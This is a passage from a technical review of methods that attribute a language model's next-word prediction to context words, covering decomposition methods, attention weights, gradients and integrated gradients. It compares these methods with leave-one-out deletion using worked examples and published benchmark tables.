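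The bias part contains everything that can't obviously be attributed to a particular word: the learned shifts in normalisation, the constants in the attention and feedforward layers, and the intercepts of the tangent lines. ΔLP never subtracts the bias part or includes it in any word's score. Only the learned constants are fixed. The intercepts depend on the neurons' values, the standard deviations used in normalisation depend on the whole context, and attention moves bias parts between positions with weights that depend on the words. Changing a context word can therefore change the bias part, and ΔLP leaves that effect out of the word's score.

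Many newer models have no learned constants in these layers, so methods built for them can divide the whole logit among the input tokens. Some of the credit may then go to the marker that opens the text. Arras and colleagues found that one decomposition gave this marker high scores in Llama 3.2 on a grammar task, although the marker carries no information about the sentence.

### How exact is the decomposition?

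Oh and Schuler describe their decomposition as exact for nearly all current transformers of the type they analyse. The parts do add up to the model's logits, apart from rounding. But many other divisions would add up just as exactly, because the model's computation determines the total but not each part's share.

Methods differ in how they divide a neuron's output among the context words. Suppose a neuron computes Swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z), where sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If word A contributes 2 to the neuron's input and word B contributes −1, the input is 1 and the output is 0.73. Oh and Schuler's rule divides this output using the tangent line at z = 1. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) holds the sigmoid factor fixed at 0.73, which replaces the function with a straight line through zero. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues,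 2025) applies softmax to the words' inputs and gives each word the resulting share of the output.

| | Word A | Word B | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the neuron | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tangent line | 1.86 | −0.93 | −0.20 | 0.73 |
| Line through zero | 1.46 | −0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Softmax shares | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Loss of output if the input is removed | 1.00 | −1.03 | – | – |

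The contributions sum to the output under all three rules, but the rules differ even on the sign of B's contribution. None of them reproduces the last row, which comes from recomputing the neuron without one of its inputs. That row's two entries sum to −0.03, so no rule whose contributions always sum to the output could match them.

With ReLU, the first two rules coincide because the tangent at a positive value already passes through the origin. The OPT model that Oh and Schuler tested uses ReLU. Even with ReLU, subtracting a word's contribution can give a completely different result from removing the word. If A contributes 2 to a neuron's input and B contributes −3, the input is −1. The neuron's output and slope are then both zero, so neither word is assigned any contribution, even though B switched the neuron off and the output would have been 2 without it.

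The same problem affects attention. In the earlier example of a head with weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, excluding the first position raises the other two to 73% and 27%. ΔLP keeps all three weights unchanged and subtracts only the word's own part of the head's output. This matters most for the last context word, whose vector produces the queries at the position where the model makes its prediction. When ΔLP subtracts "from" in "Can you stop the dog from", it keeps the attention weights that "from" helped to set.

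Some words matter mainly because they change which other words the model attends to. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the next word should be "Alice". In earlier experiments, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small solves this task. Some attention heads detect that "Bob" has occurred twice, and their output changes the queries of later heads, which then copy "Alice" instead of "Bob". A method that freezes attention weights cannot include this change in its measure of the second "Bob"'s contribution.

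*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) compares how much of this suppression three decompositions capture. A score of 0 means that the second "Bob" keeps all the credit it would normally get for predicting its own name, and 1 means that suppression cancels that credit. A method with frozen attention weights scored 0.67, a variant that also traces credit through the weights scored 0.89, and the paper's own method, UNPACK, which follows queries, keys and values separately, scored 1.09. The frozen method scored lowest, as expected, because it doesn't trace credit through the weights. It probably still captures some suppression because the later heads' weights on "Bob" are already low. Chen and colleagues point out that the task has no ground truth for these scores, so a higher score doesn't make a method better.

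Freezing the normalisation has a simpler effect, which is that it can leave the remaining logits at the wrong scale. Suppose that without word A the final vector's standard deviation would be half as large, and that the last normalisation adds no shift. Rerunning the model without A would then double the remaining logits, from 0.5, 0.8 and 0 to 1.0, 1.6 and 0. The target's probability would be 31.3% instead of 33.8%, and the drop would be 1.09 bits instead of 0.98.

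ΔLP therefore measures how much a word contributed to the computation the model ran, while deletion measures how the prediction changes when the model runs a different one. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction for UNPACK, and add that a large contribution need not be causally necessary. In GPT-2 small, they found that parts of the first layer received high credit on every prompt, including prompts that didn't contain the task they were studying.

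Some procedures fall between the two. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets the attention to one piece of text to zero and rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to one again. The other positions receive the lost attention, as they would in a rerun, but the keys and values of later text are not recomputed, so they still contain information from the removed piece.

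### Gated feedforward layers

Oh and Schuler's derivation covers feedforward layers with one nonlinear function between two matrices. Llama 3 and many other current models use gated layers, which multiply two quantities that both depend on the input x:

Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx

W and Z are learned matrices, and ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first factor is the gate. The context words can change both factors, so a tangent line for a single curve no longer covers the whole step.

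Golden solves this by treating the gate, the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants, which makes the rest of the computation linear in the input vectors. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the individual tokens' contributions together reproduced the final vector of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about one in a million, or one in a thousand at half precision. The ordinary gradient, with nothing held constant, did not reproduce it.

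Such a small error shows that the contributions add up to the right total but, as with the single neuron, it can't show that the total is divided correctly among the words. Suppose the gate is 2 and the other factor is 3, giving an output of 6. Golden's rule gives all 6 to the words behind the second factor and nothing to the words that set the gate. An even split, which one of the methods tested by Arras and colleagues uses for products, gives 3 to each factor. The closest analogue of Oh and Schuler's tangent line gives 6 to each factor and −6 to the bias. Setting either factor to zero would make the output 0, so each is responsible for all 6 when measured by removal.

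Golden also stresses that the linear version holds only at the exact input for which it was computed. The matrices are very different even a short distance away. Subtracting a word moves the calculation away from that input, but it still uses constants from the full text.

### ALTI-Logit and layer-wise relevance propagation

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* introduced ALTI-Logit in 2023. This method also uses the fact that the final vector is a sum of layer outputs. It calculates how much each layer's attention step adds to the target's logit and splits that amount among the positions the attention drew on. Because each position's vector already mixes several words by then, ALTI-Logit estimates what proportion of the vector comes from each input word and divides the position's share accordingly.

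In the paper's example, the target is "time" and the context word is "upon". Two positions add 10 and 4 logits to "time". "Upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits. Using proportions keeps the calculation compact but discards the direction of each word's contribution. "Upon" gets half of the 10 logits even if its half of the vector doesn't favour "time".

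ALTI-Logit also does not credit any word with the logits that feedforward layers add directly at the final position, whereas Oh and Schuler trace those logits back through the tangent lines. On grammar tests with GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models, tracing the mixture of words helped most when the deciding word was far from the target and made little difference otherwise.

Arras and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit with two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that divide a logit backward, layer by layer, to the input. Standard LRP holds attention weights and normalisation scales constant, as ΔLP does, and traces credit through the feedforward layers. AttnLRP splits the credit for the product of an attention weight and a value vector evenly between the two, so half passes to the queries and keys that produced the weight.

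The test used about 29,000 samples of real text in which the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. Each method scored the context words by how much they contributed to the difference between the two verbs' logits, and a good method should give the verb's subject the highest score. The table shows mean reciprocal rank, the metric Yin and Neubig used, where 1 means the subject always ranked first.

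| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The best method on GPT-2 is one of the two weaker ones on Llama, and AttnLRP moves from last place to first. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. The comparison did not include ΔLP, but standard LRP, which freezes the same weights and scales, came first on none of the four models. Since the rankings changed between models, ΔLP may also not work as well on a Llama model as on the small OPT model for which Oh and Schuler developed it.

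The 2023 paper used similar sentences but mistakenly treated the first subject in each as the right answer, even when the verb belonged to a later one. It reported a score of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small. With the correct subjects, the score is 0.81, a difference larger than the gap between the best and worst methods in most of these comparisons.

### DePass

DePass, short for decomposed forward pass, is the recent method most similar to Oh and Schuler's. It also carries a separate part for each token through one forward pass, with attention weights and normalisation scales frozen. It can track attention heads, single neurons or chosen directions in the vector space instead of tokens. DePass differs mainly in the feedforward layer, where it fixes each neuron's output and divides that output among the tokens by softmax.

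Because softmax shares are always positive, this rule gives a positive share of a positive output even to a token that pushed the neuron's input down, as word B did above. A token that contributed nothing to the neuron also gets a share, since the exponential of zero is one. If three tokens contribute 2, −1 and 0 to the input, the third receives 11% of the output.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a heuristic and defend it with a test. They ranked the tokens of short factual prompts for Llama-2-7b-chat, removed the top tenth, and ran the model on the rest. The probability of the right answer changed by 80.8% of its original value with softmax shares, against 59.4% when they divided each neuron's output in linear proportion to the inputs. When they instead kept only the top half of the tokens, where a smaller change is better, the probability changed by 81.6% with softmax shares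 and 92.3% with linear ones. With the softmax rule, they therefore identified more of the words that the answer depended on, though keeping half of the prompt seldom preserved the answer's probability.

DePass reports contributions to the target's logit and does not apply softmax to the vocabulary a second time. One of its examples shows why that step matters. For the prompt "The capital of France is", "capital" adds 8.94 logits to the target "Paris" and "France" adds 5.06, which suggests that "capital" matters more. For the target "known", another possible next word, "capital" adds 6.00 logits and "France" only 1.80. "France" therefore favors "Paris" over "known" slightly more than "capital" does, by 3.26 logits against 2.94, because much of what "capital" adds goes to both words and cancels when they are compared.

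Words of several tokens also behave differently in DePass than in ΔLP. Oh and Schuler's rules are linear once the constants are fixed, so a word's logits are the sum of its tokens' logits. In DePass, the shares depend on how many parts the method tracks. The three tokens of the surname "Darrieux" score 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36 in one prompt, a total of 6.05, but the surname scores 4.12 when the method tracks it as one part from the start. The other words' scores also change, so anyone comparing DePass scores across words has to fix the units first.

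Hong and colleagues also used DePass to find the source of a false answer. They put a false statement before a question and trained a simple classifier to detect untruthful content in the model's vectors. An existing method, TACS, removes the tokens that the classifier flags. The researchers instead used DePass to trace the flagged vectors back to the input tokens that contributed most to the signal, and removed the same number of those. On questions from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements and false alternatives, Llama-3.1-70B answered 72.2% correctly without the false statement and 9.5% with it. TACS raised accuracy to 33.3% and DePass raised it to 55.6%. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, DePass raised accuracy from 3.3% to 59.2%, close to the 60.6% it reached without the false statement.

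The advantage was smaller on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, at 76.9% against 74.5% for the 70B model, and TACS did better on these questions with two Qwen2 models. The CounterFact results still show that tracing can find useful words that examining each position would miss, because the signal often appears at a different position from the word that caused it.

### Do subtraction and removal agree?

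The direct way to measure how far ΔLP departs from deletion would be to compute both for the same words and correlate them. Oh and Schuler compared ΔLP with attention weights and gradients but not with deletion. The available evidence is about whether the words ranked highest by related decompositions matter when they are actually removed.

Hong and colleagues ran such tests on Llama-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2 models, using factual prompts and sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. On Llama-2-13b-chat, removing the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the right answer's probability substantially more than removing those ranked highest by gradient-based or attention-based methods. In the reverse test, which keeps only the top tokens, all the methods did about equally well, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead. So it is possible to find influential words in short prompts using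 frozen computations, at least with DePass's softmax rule.

Chen and colleagues' test is closer to ΔLP because one of its methods freezes attention weights without adding the softmax rule. Using GPT-2 small on 300 ordinary sentences, they replaced input vectors with zeros one after another, once in descending order of score and once in ascending order. They averaged the gap between the target's probabilities in the two orders.

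| Method | Average gap in probability | Sentences with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| LRP with frozen attention weights | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random ranking | −0.001 | 49% |

The version with frozen attention weights ranks words far better than chance, but it has the smallest gap of the four methods, and the gap is reversed or zero in 9% of sentences. These results are consistent with the idea that freezing the weights hides part of a word's effect, but they don't prove it because the methods also differ in other ways.

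Information Flow Routes, in the second row, traces how much each token feeds into the final vector. It gives the same scores whatever the target is, yet it nearly ties for first place. A method can evidently do well on this test by finding words that matter to almost any prediction at that position. A good result for a frozen decomposition is therefore weak evidence that it has found the words that matter to one particular target, which is what ΔLP is meant to measure.

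## Do attention weights and gradients pick out the same words?

Attention weights agree only weakly with the scores researchers get by removing words, and gradients have usually agreed somewhat better. Both take less computation than removal, so researchers often use them instead. But an attention weight is a share in an average inside the model, and a gradient is a rate of change, while removal measures the whole change in the output when a word is taken out.

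### Why an attention weight is not an effect

An attention head multiplies each position's attention weight by that position's value vector, so the weight alone doesn't determine the position's effect on the output. Suppose a head gives one position 90% of its attention and another 10%. If their value vectors at full weight would add 0.1 and 3 to the target's logit, respectively, the first position adds 0.09 and the second adds 0.30, which is more than three times the effect with a ninth of the weight.

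The weights are also the same for every target, because the model computes them before it scores any word in the vocabulary. In the textbook example, "all" had a much larger log-probability drop for the target "the" than for "your", but the attention on "all" is the same for both. Weights are never negative either, so they can't distinguish a word that helped the target from one that hurt it.

From the second layer on, an attention weight applies to a position rather than to a single word, because each position's vector already includes information from earlier words.

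Getting one score per word from attention also requires combining many weights. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 for each pair of positions. A plain average counts every head equally, and Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that earlier researchers found such averages unreliable. Their own method learns how much to count each head from the measured effects of removing text. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) does the same on current Gemma and Qwen models.

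Attention rollout, an older method, combines layers by multiplying their attention weights. If the last position gives half its attention to position 4 in the second layer, and position 4 gives 40% of its attention to position 2 in the first, then word 2 receives 20% of the last position's attention by that route. Rollout follows information across positions, but You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, point out that it still ignores the value vectors and the feedforward layers. They cite earlier work in which transformers performed surprisingly well after researchers replaced the learned attention with fixed patterns, which suggests that prediction depends largely on the parts that rollout leaves out.

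*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions that tell a model not to use a certain word, and compared the times the model obeyed with the times it used the word anyway. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average of 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it obeyed. "Do not" received 0.6% in both. The difference between obeying and disobeying must lie elsewhere, perhaps in what the attention heads carried from those positions, or in individual heads whose differences the average hides.

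### Jain and Wallace's comparison with removal

Jain and Wallace (2019) made the best-known comparison in *Attention is not Explanation*. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer on top, trained separately for each of several tasks: classifying texts, answering questions about a passage, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The layer produced only one set of weights, so they didn't have to average over heads or layers. If attention weights measure importance in any model, they should in one this simple.

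For each text, they removed one word at a time and recorded how much the output distribution changed, counting increases and decreases in probability alike. They also computed the absolute gradient for each word. They then used Kendall's τ to compare how each of these measures ranked the words with how the attention weights ranked them. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of words, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none. Without ties, a τ of 0.34 means that the rankings agree on 67% of pairs.

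For tasks with several classes, the table shows the range of the class averages. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately and then takes a weighted average.

| Task | Attention and removal, LSTM | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and gradients, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.33–0.34 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
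| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.44 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

In the LSTM, the average τ between attention and removal never exceeded 0.44 on any task. Removal and gradients agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, by over 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. All three scores ignored direction, so attention's lack of a sign can't explain the disagreement.

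Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM's mixing of words is responsible. The LSTM's vector for each word also depends on the words around it, so a weight on that vector is not a weight on the word alone. The simpler network doesn't mix words, and its attention weights agreed much better with the effects of removing words, by about 0.375 on average. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, had already pointed out that a word can also influence an LSTM's output through the network's memory, and attention weights don't measure that influence.

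Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, which weakens the comparison because a long text has many words that hardly matter, and their order is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace reply that such noise should have lowered the agreement between word removal and gradients just as much, but it didn't. They concede that attention might still agree with the other measures on the top few words.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

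Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models to see how the predictions would change. One LSTM gave a film review a 1% probability of being positive and attended strongly to "waste" in "what a waste of time". They found other weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction at 1%. Shuffling the weights at random moved the prediction by a median of only 0.6 percentage points. Across the datasets, they could often find weights that were almost as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than one percentage point in classification. The positive diabetes cases were an exception, probably because a few words in those records determine the answer. Jain and Wallace concluded that a picture of attention weights can't explain a prediction if completely different weights give the same prediction.

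Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reject this second argument. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace inserted new weights by hand, separately for each text, which does not show that any trained model would produce them. It's also not surprising that many sets of weights lead to the same output, since the film reviews in the data average 179 tokens and the classifier reduces each review to a single number.

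Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training LSTMs with equal weights on every word. On the news and newsgroup datasets, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as the best value) fell by less than 0.01. They set these two datasets aside, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

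Next, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a much simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help this network. They also trained a second LSTM to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words, and tested its weights the same way.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
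| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights do mark informative words. The rival model's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. I take this as good evidence that learned attention isn't arbitrary.

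This is not evidence that attention weights measure the effect of removing a word, and Wiegreffe and Pinter don't claim it is. They call the correlation results "convincing" and don't dispute them. They also confirm that a rival model can be trained to make nearly the same predictions as the original with different attention. With a milder setting, their rivals matched the original's F1 scores on all four datasets while their attention weights were quite different. Removal scores depend only on a model's outputs, so they would be the same for the original and a rival if the outputs also matched on the shortened texts.

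Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what the explanation is for. Attention may give a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to people, without giving a faithful one, which would show what the prediction depended on. Only faithfulness matters for a measure meant to replace the change in next-word probability.

### Gradient norm and input × gradient

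A gradient shows how fast the output changes as someone nudges the input. Let f be the log probability of the target, x_k the input vector of context word k, and g_k the gradient of f with respect to x_k. The gradient has one entry for each entry of x_k. Researchers turn it into a single score in several ways:

- gradient norm: ‖g_k‖, the length of the gradient
- input × gradient: x_k · g_k, the sum of the products of matching entries
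- norm of input × gradient: the length of the list of those products, before anyone adds them up

Different ways of scoring a word from its gradient can give very different results. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) and the word's input vector is (4, −3). The gradient norm is 5. Multiplying the vectors element by element gives 12 and −12, so input × gradient is 0 if the products are summed, but about 17 if their norm is taken. The output is sensitive to this word's vector, but to a first approximation the vector as a whole neither helps nor hurts the target. Yin and Neubig use the sum, which keeps the sign, while Oh and Schuler use the norm, which discards it.

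Input × gradient has the clearest link to removal. If a researcher replaces x_k with zeros, the change in the input is −x_k, and the first-order estimate of the drop is

f(x) − f(x with x_k = 0) ≈ x_k · g_k

This estimate approximates the effect of replacing x_k with a zero vector. It doesn't account for the fact that deleting a word also shifts the positions of later words. In models that add a position vector to each word's input vector, setting x_k to zero removes both vectors.

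Liaw and colleagues express the same relation as a series. They suppress a token gradually, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully suppressed), and expand the model's output in powers of the amount of suppression. The gradient gives the first term, but the effect of removing the token is the sum of all the terms, so the gradient alone is accurate only if the later terms are small or cancel. They warn that the first term can underestimate the effect of a deletion and can fail when pieces of context interact.

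The gradient norm measures sensitivity to a small change in the word's vector in any direction, including directions that lead to no actual word. It doesn't depend on how large that vector is, and it doesn't estimate the effect of removing the word.

### Why gradients shrink when the model is confident

The log probability of the target t is its logit minus the log of the softmax denominator:

ln P(t) = z_t − ln Σ_v exp(z_v)

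The derivative of log P(t) with respect to the target's own logit is 1 − P(t), and with respect to the logit of any other word w it is −P(w). As P(t) approaches 1, all these derivatives approach zero, because the other words' probabilities sum to 1 − P(t). The chain rule computes the gradient for every context word from these derivatives, so that gradient shrinks too, an effect called saturation.

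In the simplest case, the vocabulary has two words and one context word supplies all the evidence. It adds 4.6 to the target's logit, and the rival's logit stays at 0. The target's probability is then 99%. Without the context word both logits are 0 and the probability is 50%. The log-probability drop is

log₂ 0.99 − log₂ 0.50 ≈ 0.985 bits

If the logit is proportional to the word's input vector, the input × gradient score is the word's contribution of 4.6 multiplied by the slope, 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The result is 0.046 in natural logarithms, or 0.066 bits. This is about a fifteenth of the word's removal score, even though the word accounts for the entire preference.

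The same calculation for other cases shows that the size of the error depends on where the prediction starts.

| Log odds from the word | Log odds from everything else | Probability before and after removal | Log-probability drop | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0 | 99% → 50% | 0.985 bits | 0.066 bits |
| 0.4 | 0 | 60% → 50% | 0.26 bits | 0.23 bits |
| 4.6 | −4.6 | 50% → 1% | 5.65 bits | 3.32 bits |
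| −4.6 | 4.6 | 50% → 99% | −0.985 bits | −3.32 bits |

Input × gradient is lower than the true value in every row. This always happens when the logits are linear in the input, because the curve of log probability against the logits lies below its tangent lines. The method therefore underestimates how much helpful words raise the target's log probability and overestimates how much harmful words lower it. In a real transformer the logits are not linear in the input, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

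In the two-word case, this kind of saturation doesn't change the order of context words within one prediction, because the factor 1 − P(t) shrinks all their scores by the same proportion. It does distort comparisons across targets. In the first two rows, removal ranks the word behind the 99% prediction well above the one behind the 60% prediction, while input × gradient ranks it below. Oh and Schuler warn that this makes gradients especially misleading for large, well-trained models, which often assign nearly all the probability to one next token.

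A researcher can avoid this problem by taking the gradient of a logit, or of the difference between two logits, but the score is then no longer a change in log probability. In the first row, the gradient of the log odds is 4.6, exactly the drop in log odds. ΔLP avoids the problem by applying softmax again after the subtraction, so it gives the full 0.985 bits in this example.

Saturation can also occur deeper in the network, where ΔLP does not correct for it. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would lower the output by 1. ΔLP uses the tangent line at that point, which is flat, so it also gives x a score of zero.

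### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method starts from a baseline input x′ that should contain no information, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and averages the gradients along the way:

IG_k = (x_k − x′_k) · ∫₀¹ ∇_{x_k} f(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the two-word case with a zero baseline, the slope starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.01. Adding up the contributions along the whole path gives 0.985 bits, the same value as removal gives. About half of that comes from the first fifth of the path, before the prediction saturates. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) examines this uneven contribution as a problem.

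A computer has to approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. With the sum that Sundararajan and colleagues give, 20 steps yield 0.91 bits in the two-word case and 100 steps yield 0.97. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The scores of all the words should add up to f(x) − f(x′), so a researcher can check the total and add more steps if it is off.

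That total also distinguishes integrated gradients from removal. Removal compares the full context with one that lacks a single word, while integrated gradients divide up the difference between the full context and one that lacks every word. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients attribute the entire change in output to x₁, because it is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline. But setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so removal gives each a score of 1.

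The choice of baseline can change a score as much as the choice of method. In the two-word case, the score falls from 0.985 to 0.17 bits if the baseline is the vector of another word that adds 2 to the target's logit, and rises to 3.05 bits if the baseline word subtracts 2 instead. Each score correctly measures the word's effect relative to its baseline, just as the score from replacing a word instead of deleting it depends on the filler.

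For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros as the baseline. They admit that no real word has this vector, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of zeros represents the limit of unimportance. In their translation example, they kept the markers at the start and end of the sentence and set everything else to zero. Zero vectors are unlike the input a language model is trained on, and so are the many intermediate inputs that integrated gradients uses between the baseline and the real input.

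### Agreement in transformers

Oh and Schuler compared ΔLP with attention weights and gradients in OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model from 2022. They used the development sets of two English corpora, with 9,603 sentences from CoNLL-2012 (news, magazines, telephone conversations, blogs and the Bible) and 1,700 from the *Wall Street Journal* corpus. Each data point paired one context token with one target token. Because the model read whole articles when they fit in its context window, there were 163,309,857 data points for CoNLL-2012 and 25,900,924 for the *Wall Street Journal* corpus.

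For each point, they calculated ΔLP, the attention weight averaged over the heads of each layer, the gradient norm, and the norm of input × gradient. They then computed Pearson's correlation between ΔLP and each of the other measures. This correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation.

All the correlations were weak in both collections. The gradient measures correlated more strongly with ΔLP than the attention weights did. Oh and Schuler attribute this to the gradient with respect to the input vector, which reflects every computation in the network, as their decomposition does. Among the attention weights, those of the first layer correlated most strongly with ΔLP. Heads in that layer still attend to single words rather than to the mixtures of words that heads in later layers attend to.

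The experiment was meant to show that ΔLP does not simply copy the older measures, and the result does show that. It is weaker evidence on whether the measures pick out the same words, because Oh and Schuler pooled all the targets. Two measures could rank the context words identically for every target and still correlate weakly when the targets are pooled, because their scales can vary differently from one target to the next. Attention weights sum to one at each position, so the average weight is 10% with ten tokens of context and 0.1% with a thousand, whereas ΔLP values don't have to sum to a fixed total. Saturation also shrinks gradients for some targets and not for others. A rank correlation for each target, like the one Jain and Wallace computed for each text, would answer the question more directly.

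You et al. calculated a separate correlation for each text, using a BERT model they had trained to classify sentiment. They hid one token at a time from the model's attention, recorded the change in the predicted label's logit, and compared these removal scores with four other methods. One of these, CP-LRP, is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that treats the attention weights as constants, unlike AttnLRP.

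| Method | Correlation with removal, SST | Correlation with removal, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Integrated gradients did no better than attention here, so the advantage of gradients in the earlier studies doesn't extend to every gradient method. The result may be partly due to how You et al. scaled each text's scores to sum to one. If they divided by the total, a negative total would reverse the sign of that text's correlation, and integrated gradients can easily have negative totals.

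CP-LRP's strong result on short sentences is more surprising, since removing a word changes the attention weights and CP-LRP ignores this. You et al. suggest that AttnLRP's linear estimate of the softmax inside attention is so poor that leaving the step out does less damage. When several positions have large and similar comparison scores, the weights look flat and the local slope shows little, although removing one of those positions could change the output a lot. CP-LRP's result is encouraging for ΔLP, which freezes the same weights, but it comes from a classifier that reads in both directions, not from next-word prediction.

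### What a low correlation does not show

A low correlation between two measures doesn't show which of them is wrong. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), Neely and colleagues argued in 2021 that judging one method by its agreement with another makes sense only if the other is already close to ideal. They also found little agreement among a range of methods. Jain and Wallace likewise say they don't regard gradients or removal as the correct standard for judging attention.

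Removing a word directly measures how the prediction changes when that word is missing. The result holds only for the chosen method of removal, though, and some of the disagreement with attention or gradients could come from the model's response to unfamiliar input. For other questions, such as which positions an attention head read from, the attention weight is the right measure and removal is indirect.

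High agreement would also not show that the rankings are right, since two methods can share a fault. Chaszczewicz describes a test in which researchers scrambled the learned weights of image classifiers or trained them on random labels. Most of the gradient-based methods they tried still produced pictures that looked like sensible explanations. Those methods would have agreed with one another about networks that had learned nothing useful. Researchers need a separate test of which ranking best reflects what the model depends on.

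### Choosing between the measures

The measures also differ in what they require and what their values mean. In the table, gradients are of the log probability, and input × gradient is the signed sum.

| Measure | Unit | Shows direction? | Cost for one target token | Access needed | Target of several tokens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Share of a head's attention | No | One run | Inside of the model | No natural rule | Same for every target |
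| Gradient norm | Log probability per unit of input | No | One run forward, one backward | Inside of the model | Norms don't add up | Ignores the size of the word's vector |
| Input × gradient | Bits, estimated | Yes | One run forward, one backward | Inside of the model | Scores add up | Saturation |
| Integrated gradients | Bits | Yes | Usually 20 to 300 gradients | Inside of the model | Scores add up | Depends on the baseline |
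| ΔLP | Bits | Yes | One run, with extra arithmetic | Inside of the model | Scores add up | Freezes attention weights |
| Leave-one-out | Bits | Yes | One extra run per context word | Output probabilities only | Scores add up | Unfamiliar input |

Leave-one-out is the only one of the six that works when a model's internal values are hidden, as long as the model's owner reveals the target's probability.

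Oh and Schuler note that attention weights and gradient norms, unlike ΔLP, apply to one target token at a time. Signed input × gradient, like ΔLP, can score a target of several tokens. Log probabilities add up along a phrase, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a context word's scores for "Par" and "is" add up to its score for "Paris". Gradient norms don't add up this way, because gradients that point in opposite directions can cancel, which makes the norm of their sum smaller than the sum of their norms.

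## Which method best finds the words a prediction depends on?

No attribution method has performed best across models, tasks and tests. Researchers compare methods by faithfulness, which is how well a method's ranking of the words reflects what the prediction depends on. Nobody has a list of the words a model used, so researchers usually change the text according to the ranking and see how the prediction changes. How they change the text strongly affects which method scores best.

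### Removing the top words, or keeping only those

The two standard tests are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For comprehensiveness, a researcher removes the top-ranked words, and the probability of the model's answer should fall sharply if the ranking is good. For sufficiency, the researcher keeps only the top-ranked words, and the probability should hardly fall. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, average both over every cut-off l, from no words to all of them:

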